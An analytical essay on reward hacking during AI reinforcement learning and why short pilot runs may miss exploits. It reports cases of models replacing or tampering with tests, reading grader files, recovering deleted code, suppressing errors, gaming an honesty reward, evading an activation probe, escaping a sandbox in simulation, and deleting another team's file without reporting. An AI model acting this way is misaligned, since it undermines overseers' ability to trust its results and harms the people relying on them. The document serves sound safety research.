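The best-known late exploit comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an area with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment of play, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing directly for doing so. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

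| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the shelter walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
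| Later still | Hiders lock every box before they build |

An agent can ride a box because of a flaw in the simulator's physics. It can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground, and if it grips the box underneath it, the box moves too. The scoring was not at fault, because the seekers were still finding hiders, which the reward was designed to encourage.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last new strategy, but the seekers learned to ride boxes about 270 million games later. That was more than twice as many games as all the earlier stages had taken together. With the standard settings, training took 34 hours to reach ramp locking. At that pace, riding boxes would take about four days to appear, so a developer who stopped after two days would have missed it.

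Smaller batches held the agents back too. Halving the standard batch size of 64,000 barely changed how many games the agents needed to learn to lock the ramps, but at 16,000 and 8,000 they never learned to. Baker and colleagues write that these runs "never converged", while OpenAI's web summary of the study says only that the agents did not get there "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have with more time. The agents also developed fewer strategies when the researchers made the starting layout less random, so a pilot in a simplified simulator could miss the exploit however long it ran.

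The delay was partly due to the opponents, since seekers gained little from riding boxes while they could still use the ramps directly. A language model that trains against a fixed verifier has no opponent to change its incentives. Something similar might still happen if developers close loopholes one at a time during a run, since each repair would increase the incentive to find another.

### A learned reward that wears out

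Many language models are trained using a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as training optimizes more strongly for a reward model's score. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used their scores as proxies for the true reward.

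To measure how far training had moved the policy, they used the *KL divergence* from the initial policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the initial policy gives it. The average is over the trained policy's answers. If every answer it now gives is 100 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

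With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where the initial policy scores zero. The constant $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast true reward rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimization erodes the gain. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so true reward peaked later and higher.

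Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$, which reaches zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, or about 10.3. True reward is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, or about 28. In the experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a pilot reaches $d=4$ after 400 steps, the full run looks like this:

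| Steps | $d$ | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 400 (pilot ends) | 4 | 16 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 3.09 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 2,800 | 28 | 784 | 0.01 |

The pilot shows only improvement. The gains shrink from 1.58 in the first 200 steps to 0.76 in the next 200, but gains shrink in most successful training too. The proxy reward also gives no sign of the later decline, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

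A developer who could measure the true reward during the pilot might fit the curve and extend it. Gao and his co-authors had some success extrapolating for *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They chose a formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, however, the position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. In the example, estimating $\beta$ as 0.27 instead of 0.30 would move the predicted peak from about step 1,030 to about step 1,490. The formula also probably fails near $d=0$, where it gives an infinite slope, so the first steps of a run provide poor data for fitting it.

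### Two policy sizes and one peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also compares policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less. But the two policies reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and true reward.

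For this kind of flaw, a small policy might show roughly how far a larger one can safely train, provided the pilot run goes past the peak. The developer would have to match the two runs by KL, because the larger policy moved less in the same number of steps. A limit found with best-of-n sampling would not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for the same improvement.

Gao and his co-authors acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a rule. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

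*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact equation, which a developer would need in order to extrapolate.

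Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the best possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, using more KL can't raise the best possible gain, and the policy risks over-optimizing the proxy. The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, and it held for reward models of three sizes.

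Under this law, much more data allows only a little more training. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only doubles $\ln M$. If KL grows with the square of the steps, doubling a run's length quadruples its KL, and keeping up would require raising $M$ to the fourth power. These figures suggest that a reward model good enough for a pilot may be far from good enough for a run several times as long. They don't set a practical limit on steps, because much of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

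### Sudden onset in coding

True reward declines gradually with a learned reward model, but hacking can take over much faster when a coding environment has a loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, where Qwen3-4B could replace the function that tested its code, hacking took over after about 80 to 100 steps. The researchers counted a run as hacked once hacks outnumbered correct solutions in a training step.

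Finding the exploit probably didn't take most of that time. At 256 rollouts per step, the policy's starting rate of 0.09 percent is about one hack or attempt every four steps. Many of those attempts would have failed, but the behaviour was already present for training to amplify. A 50-step pilot would have ended well before hacks outnumbered correct solutions.

More training also changed what the policy did after it had learned to hack. By the end of the 200-step runs, 79 percent of answers were hacks, and another 14 percent replaced the tests even though the solution was correct. Towards the end of some runs, those correct solutions became rarer while hacks became more common. Stopping soon after hacking began would therefore have understated the damage.

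The same researchers later doubled the run length to 400 steps and increased the number of seeds, which fix a run's random choices such as problem order, from three to ten (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*). They report that all ten runs hacked on the standard set of hard problems when trained without a monitor. On an easier set, only six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The model's starting score was 20 percent on the hard set and 49 percent on the easy one, so hacking could raise its score less on the easy set, as on Wu and Tang's easier problems.

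A single run on the easy problems would have had a 40 percent chance of showing no hacking, even at 400 steps. Running three seeds would have cut that chance to about 6 percent. In this environment, a developer who chooses easier problems to save money should at least run several seeds.

### A safeguard that seemed to work

The two studies also tested a safeguard called screening, which removes rollouts flagged as hacks before they can affect training. One version used the researchers' own exact labels, so it removed every hack. They judged it successful in the 200-step experiments, where hacking rose to only 0.9 percent, but in the 400-step experiments hacking broke out in four of ten runs.

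Screening removed the hacks but kept rollouts in which the policy replaced the tests and also solved the problem correctly. Those rollouts still earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing test replacement, and the extra steps may have given it time to become more common. Chance could also explain the earlier result. If 40 percent of runs hack, there is about a 22 percent chance that none of three runs would hack.

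The necessary pilot length also varied between environments. Wong and colleagues trained the same model to write short biographies, using a reward that overweighted the number of facts. The model learned to invent facts so early that the researchers cut those runs to 200 steps. A pilot long enough for biographies could easily be too short for code, and it is difficult to predict when a model will start using even a known exploit.

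### Longer runs that found nothing new

To test whether easier problems reduced hacking or only delayed it, Wong and colleagues extended the easy-problem runs from 400 to 800 steps. Neither hacking nor coding performance changed significantly, so they concluded that training had converged and that easier problems had reduced hacking. Because of the cost, they did not extend the other runs.

The result makes a short delay unlikely but is weaker evidence against a long one. Suppose each of the four runs that hadn't hacked by step 400 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting at every later step. There would still be about a 20 percent chance that none of them hacked by step 800. Each would then have a one in three chance of starting in the next 400 steps. Training for 800 steps is also short compared with the 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, and production runs may be longer still.

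In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer run on a different task. Their system writes code to reproduce a chart from a picture, compares the result with the original and revises the code. An automatic procedure sets the reward by comparing the text, layout, style and colours of the two charts. The researchers trained for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and had GPT-4o score the charts separately. The reward and GPT-4o's scores rose together, with no sign of hacking. After step 1,500, visual quality fell slightly, from 3.6 to 3.5.

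The choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the length of training. When Duan and colleagues replaced the comparison procedure with a language model judge, the policy quickly learned to exploit it, and the reward rose almost to its maximum while the separate quality scores stayed low. A short pilot would have exposed that flaw if it had measured quality separately.

Two things limit how much the clean 2,000-step run can show. First, GPT-4o's scores matched human judgments fairly well on simple charts, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but poorly on complex ones, at 0.32. The test collection includes many complex charts, so the check could have missed a gradual loss of quality. Second, the small dip is hard to interpret. In the worked example above, true reward falls by only 9 percent between steps 1,000 and 1,500 and then falls faster, so an almost flat curve could be a stable plateau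 or the start of a steeper decline.

### Converged, or waiting for a discovery?

A flat reward curve is reassuring only if an exploit would fail to spread even after turning up in a rollout. The curve can be just as flat when an exploit would spread but hasn't turned up yet. Baker and colleagues thought the agents in their hide-and-seek experiment had run out of new strategies after the fourth, but the agents then found two more.

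A run can look finished only because its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has fallen. Wong and colleagues used a cosine schedule, a common choice that shrinks the updates as the planned end of training approaches. A policy trained this way changes little near the end, whether or not it has exploits left to find. Extending a run tests for late discoveries only if the updates stay large enough for the policy to keep learning.

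A developer can also check how many problems the policy still fails, because those are where training would reinforce an exploit most strongly.

It also helps to record when the first hack appears separately from when hacking takes over. Wong and colleagues did this when they compared the usual all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit for each test passed. With partial credit, the first hacks appeared no later, but hacking took over slightly later, though the difference was not statistically significant. This delay occurred because partial credit raised the average score and made each early hack stand out less. A developer who tracked only the overall hacking rate would have thought that the policy took longer to find the exploit.

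It is also useful to count failed and harmless hacking attempts. In the screening experiment, no successful hacks reached the updates, but counting the rollouts that replaced the tests would have shown that the behavior was becoming more common. A rise in such attempts means the run hasn't converged. A count of zero doesn't show whether the policy stopped trying the exploit or never tried it.

Whether to spend a limited budget on longer runs or more seeds depends on why the exploit hasn't appeared. On the easy coding problems, six of ten runs had hacked by step 400 and no more did when the length was doubled, so more seeds would have been more useful. In hide-and-seek, each new strategy built on earlier ones, so short runs would have ended before the seekers could ride boxes, no matter how many there were. A developer who doesn't know what the exploit is can't tell which case applies, so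 they have reason to run several short pilots and at least one long one.

A run that shows no hacking can also weaken the detector that the developer relies on. In one run, Wong and colleagues penalized the policy whenever a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, flagged an answer as a hack. The policy never hacked during the 400 steps, and its answers looked normal, but its internal activity shifted until the probe seldom flagged anything. In tests on known hacks, the share that the probe caught fell from 89 to 48 percent. If hacking had started later in that run, the probe would probably have missed about half of it.

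## What has the growth of reinforcement learning compute done to the problem?

Reinforcement learning runs have grown so quickly that a pilot run with a fixed compute budget now covers a smaller share of the full run. The extra compute goes to more steps, more attempts at each task, longer attempts and more training environments, and each of these gives the policy new chances to find an exploit. In 2026 Anthropic and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi both reported reward hacking in full-scale runs whose environments they had checked beforehand.

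### How fast the runs have grown

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI quoted the essay later that year and pointed to OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI trained with ten times as much compute as o1 and released four months after it. The tenfold figure almost certainly covers only the reinforcement learning stage. A pilot that used a tenth of the compute of o1's run would have used only a hundredth of o3's.

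Khatri and colleagues describe a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Epoch AI calculated that if this pace continued, reinforcement learning would within about a year use as much compute as the largest training runs of any kind. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

The size of this stage relative to pretraining varies enormously between models:

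| Model | Developer | Compute as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | about 20% |
| Composer 1.5 | Cursor | over 100% |

The first three figures are Epoch AI's rough estimates for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the closely related DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 percent. Microsoft and Nvidia needed less reinforcement learning because they first trained their models to imitate other reasoning models. The last figure comes from *Introducing Composer 1.5*, by the coding tool maker Cursor, and covers all training after pretraining. Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model.

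The largest developers disclose little about their reinforcement learning compute, but their total compute spending is rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning may also be taking a larger share, since the scaling laws in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) imply that its share should rise as total budgets grow.

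### Where the extra compute goes

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of one recent run. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Generating rollouts took 43.8 percent of the cost, updating the policy 43.5 percent and grading the remaining 12.7 percent. Here is how the run compares with two earlier ones:

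| | Phi-4-reasoning | Khatri's longest run | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 90 | 7,400 | at least 30 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 512 | at least 2,048 | 25,088 |
| Tokens per rollout | about 10,000 | up to about 14,000 | 110,000 to 150,000 |
| Total rollouts | about 46,000 | at least 15 million | at least 750,000 |

Xiaomi's run would look like the smallest of the three if steps were the only measure. Its first 30 steps also produced far fewer rollouts than Khatri's whole run, but each rollout was about ten times as long. A developer therefore has to compare a pilot with its target run on several measures to know how much of the target run the pilot covers.

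Extra training steps allow more time to amplify a rare exploit, and they also make the policy better at carrying one out. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives an example from a production run. For some training tasks, the company deleted a feature from a working program and asked the policy to rewrite it, using the program's tests as the reward. As the policy improved, it found increasingly sophisticated ways to avoid the work. In one case it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the file format to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another it decompiled Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. A less skilled policy might not have been able to exploit the same files.

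Xiaomi saw a less dramatic change. It trained its smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on coding tasks with and without a grader that compares the quality of passing solutions. Without the grader, the model increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened validation checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. These workarounds make a pass more likely, so they would not be detectable from the pass rate alone.

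More rollouts per prompt matter most on tasks that the policy can't solve without cheating. If the policy uses an exploit in 1 percent of its rollouts on such a task, a group of 8 rollouts has about an 8 percent chance of including the exploit, and a group of 64 has about a 47 percent chance.

A common way of saving compute then concentrates training on those rare successes. Xiaomi drops every task on which all attempts pass or all fail, since identical scores provide no training signal. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 tasks that the policy can't solve honestly, and that it uses an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the filter removes the roughly 984 tasks that produce only failures. The other 16 stay in the batch, and training on those tasks rewards only the exploit.

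Longer rollouts give the policy more chances within each attempt. According to Cursor, a rollout can include hundreds of tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. If each call had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a leaked solution, a rollout with 10 calls would expose one about 0.1 percent of the time, and a rollout with 300 calls about 3 percent of the time. (Real calls depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide.)

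Longer rollouts also allow exploits that take several steps. In one of Xiaomi's bug-fixing tasks, the policy was supposed to repair an old version of pytest, a testing tool. Instead, it installed a newer release to look for a more recent fix and read the corrected source code. A pilot run with a tight limit on rollout length could cut off a sequence like this before it earned any reward.

Reviewers also have more to read. A rollout of 130,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, and Xiaomi's policy produced 25,000 such rollouts in every step.

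### More environments than people can check

Each new environment brings its own verifier, files and leftover traces of the solution, any of which may contain a flaw. Demand for environments has grown quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

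Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations", and several interviewees said the main bottleneck was keeping quality high while producing more. Finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work.

A pilot on a sample of the environments can easily miss the flawed ones. Suppose a target run uses 5,000 environments, and 50 of them (1 percent) have an exploitable flaw. A pilot on 100 environments chosen at random has a 37 percent chance of including none of the flawed ones.

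The usual test of difficulty can also let bad tasks through. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, so that it has something to learn from. A task with no honest solution could pass this test if the model found an exploit once in 128 attempts, and it would look hard but useful unless someone read the successful attempt.

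### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Developers decide much of a large run's design through smaller experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. It argues that frontier companies have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. Xiaomi's comparison with and without the grader was a pilot of this kind, using the smaller of the company's two models, only coding tasks, and a batch size of 128, compared with 1,568 prompts in the main run.

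To turn such pilots into a forecast, Khatri and colleagues use the saturating curve introduced at the start, which climbs from the initial pass rate to a ceiling. For their own recipe they estimated a ceiling of 0.61. With invented values for the other constants, the curve might be

$$R_C = 0.30+\frac{0.61-0.30}{1+5{,}000/C},$$

where $C$ is compute in GPU-hours. This curve predicts a pass rate of 49 percent after 8,000 GPU-hours, 54 percent after 16,000, 58 percent after 50,000 and almost 60 percent after 100,000.

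They usually fitted the curve to the first half of a run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, and then trained for longer to check the prediction. The predictions held from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours in their tests of individual design choices. They also held from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours on Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one used for the extension to 100,000. Three repeat runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

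The method is useful because a pilot's ranking of two designs can reverse at scale. Small-batch runs did better at first, but larger-batch runs overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. In both cases, a developer who picked the leader after a short pilot would have chosen wrongly, whereas the fitted curves predicted the eventual winner.

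But successful exploits count towards the pass rate that the curve forecasts. Suppose the forecast is 58 percent and the run reaches exactly that. The policy may be solving 58 percent of the tasks legitimately, or it may be solving 50 percent legitimately and passing another 8 percent through exploits. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases.

An exploit that works on every task would be easier to notice if it spread after the pilot, because it would push the pass rate above the predicted ceiling. A run that clearly beats its forecast is therefore worth inspecting. This check fails if the policy was already using the exploit regularly during the pilot, because the developer would then have fitted the curve to scores inflated by cheating.

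Khatri and colleagues also saw a gap open between the measured score and broader performance without any exploit. In their small-batch runs, results on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising.

### What Anthropic found during its own runs

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a tendency to hack rewards, which the company did not detect until late in training. Anthropic has been building tools to monitor for such behaviour since then. It started with a handful of classifiers and eventually reviewed every environment automatically, before and during training runs.

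Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed its Claude Mythos Preview model in April, reports that the company found and fixed numerous flaws, including potential reward hacks, by reviewing environments before training. The company still trained on some problematic environments that the review had not caught in time. It had not measured how effective the review was, so the share of flaws missed is unknown.

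In February 2026, during the Mythos Preview run, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the prompt had never mentioned a reviewer. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

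The notes would have been hard to predict by testing environments one at a time. Anthropic traced them to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer, from which the habit spread to other tasks. In a pilot with only those other tasks, nothing would have led the policy to start writing such notes.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them and remove their flaws. A person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which it tries to avoid because such training could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

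In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The problems included broken tasks and misconfigured software as well as reward hacking, so the share with a usable exploit was presumably lower.

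Better detection did not always lead to a repair, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Rollout monitoring also had gaps. When Anthropic tested it on a varied set of realistic hacks, it detected about 90 percent of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It did not reliably detect some hacks in which the model did only the graded part of a task, or one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

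Anthropic trained a model on 80 real flawed environments to find out how much harm they can do. In each, either a model had hacked the reward during a training run or a review had found that a model could. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score highly, and in simulations it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Models without this training misbehaved less. But Anthropic chose all 80 environments because they were hackable, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would behave after training on a few of them among thousands of sound ones.

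### Why did the exploits surface late?

None of these accounts separates the effect of a longer run from the effects of the policy's growing ability or of adding new environments. They also describe checks on environments rather than small-scale training runs, so they don't show directly that a clean pilot run misled anyone. They do show that flaws survive serious checking and that a full-scale run can then expose them.

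Late discovery may also reflect poor monitoring. Sonnet 3.7 could have been hacking from early in its training, since Anthropic says only that it *detected* the tendency late. If so, a short pilot would have contained the evidence, and the company would have needed a better detector rather than a longer run. With Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic was able to return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, so the model must have learned it during the run. The company does not say whether a smaller or earlier model would have learned it from the same environments.

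Composer 2.5 started from the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, so a larger pretrained model can't explain its more sophisticated workarounds. But for Composer 2.5, Cursor used far more synthetic tasks, introduced new training methods and made the tasks harder as the run went on. The policy may have looked for workarounds because it had become more skilled, or because it had fewer tasks that it could do honestly.

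Xiaomi's run suggests that a larger scale need not lead to runaway hacking. Before training, the company had an agent search its environments for exploits, and it repaired the environments until the agent could find no more. It then audited rollouts throughout the run, because the policy might find new exploits as it improved, and gave no reward to confirmed hacks. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout. At 25,088 rollouts per step, however, 2 percent would be about 500 hacks per step, and the count excludes any hacks the graders did not recognize.

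Anthropic, Cursor and Xiaomi all now monitor for hacking during their full-scale runs. Saved checkpoints would also let them test the competing explanations without repeating a run. If an early checkpoint never uses an exploit in a given environment and a late one often does, training has changed the policy. If both use it as soon as they are placed in a new environment, the environment is the cause, and a short pilot there would have been enough to find the flaw.

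## If newer models cheat less, is small-scale testing still misleading?

Some of the most capable models of late 2026 rarely cheat in tests, which suggests that reward hacking doesn't simply rise with capability. But those low rates were measured on finished models in particular tests, while a pilot is meant to predict what a policy will learn from a reward. The rates are therefore weak evidence that a larger target model will probably behave better than the pilot model did, or that a developer can treat a clean pilot as a cautious guide.

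### The evidence that newer models cheat less

The best support for the objection comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

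| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% | Faisal |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Faisal |
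| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Faisal |

Chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, but it could easily change the order near the top. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, an older model in the same family. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

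An average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, has an average hack rate of 0.8 percent. That is a good result for a finished product, but a developer who then trained the model on tasks like the one bad scenario would start from a hack rate of 20 percent.

### Ability and inclination

Whether a policy hacks depends on its *ability* to find an exploit and carry it out, and on its *inclination* to use an exploit within its ability. Let $a$ be the share of rollouts in which the policy could carry out the exploit, and $u$ the share of those in which it does. The hack rate is then

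$$h = a\,u .$$

Suppose a small model can carry out the exploit in only 2 percent of rollouts but uses it in 90 percent of those, for a hack rate of 1.8 percent. A large model can carry out the exploit in 90 percent of rollouts and uses it in 1 percent of those, so its hack rate is 0.9 percent and it looks twice as safe.

Now train both with a reward that pays for the exploit. The small model can't exceed 2 percent until its ability improves. The large model only has to become more willing. Under the idealized rule used earlier, with the log-odds of using the exploit rising by 0.05 per step, $u$ climbs from 1 to 50 percent in 92 steps, which takes the hack rate to 45 percent. (Real training changes ability and inclination together, so the split is a simplification.)

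Released models differ in both respects. The two models that EleutherAI fine-tuned found exploits equally often when asked to look for them, but one used them far more often without being asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested inclination specifically by giving 13 models multi-step technical tasks that all had honest solutions. The models worked in a sandbox with a command line and Python, and their instructions didn't mention evaluation or oversight. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

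DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had an exploit rate of only 0.6 percent. Each model attempted 40 single tasks and another 140 as parts of longer chains, so the rates would correspond to 1 exploit in 180 tasks for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. The models are the same size, so size can't explain the gap. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence of an association, but not as proof that reinforcement learning caused it, because all of the training after pretraining differs. R1-Zero is probably also better at reasoning, so it may have become more able to find exploits as well as more inclined to use them.

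A run with OpenAI's o3 shows that a model may be inclined to cheat even when it doesn't need to. The task was to extract identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls to do properly. The model listed the files in its folder, found one that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two calls. Once Thaman removed the grader's files from the sandbox, o3 solved the task honestly. Simple changes to harden the environments cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 percent, without reducing the number of tasks that models solved. A low hack rate can therefore also come from a well-built test with few exploits.

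### A capable model that cheated more than its predecessors

By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a very capable model, had a record-high detected cheating rate in June 2026, less than six months before the tracker appeared. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested it on a suite of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

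The cheating made it impossible to say how capable the model was. METR estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on what to do with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
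| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which means GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every attempt at them.

METR published no figure for the cheating rate, so there is nothing to set beside the 1.1 percent that GPT-6.2 Sol scored on the tracker in November. OpenAI may have trained the habit out of its models in between, or the tracker's tasks may give them less reason to cheat. METR also notes that the prompts in its agent software and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. (It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

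Wider comparisons don't show a clear trend in either direction. Roth and colleagues measured how often 12 models hacked in 21 text games, and how often they won without hacking. The correlation between the models' average rates of honest wins and hacking is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation with so few models.

### Harder tasks bring the hacking back

Scale usually refers to model size and training length, but a target run also tends to have harder tasks than its pilot. Thaman found that models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants. Thaman suggests that the big developers' training suppresses hacking only when the model can still solve the task honestly.

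In puzzle experiments by Roth and colleagues, harder puzzles also usually brought more hacking. The experiments tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty level had only ten games, so the individual rates are rough, but the trend was similar across quite different puzzles. Rogero adds that models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are blocked.

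This helps reconcile the tracker with METR's result. Suppose a model cheats on 1 percent of the tasks it can solve and 30 percent of those it can't. On a benchmark where it can solve 95 percent of the tasks, its hack rate is about 2.5 percent. On a benchmark where it can solve only half, the rate is 15.5 percent, even though its ability and its tendency to cheat are the same.

On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable model gets stuck less often and so has less reason to cheat. But developers often make the tasks harder as the model improves, as Cursor did while training Composer 2.5. The model in the target run may well get stuck as often as the small model did in the pilot, and it will be better at finding ways to cheat.

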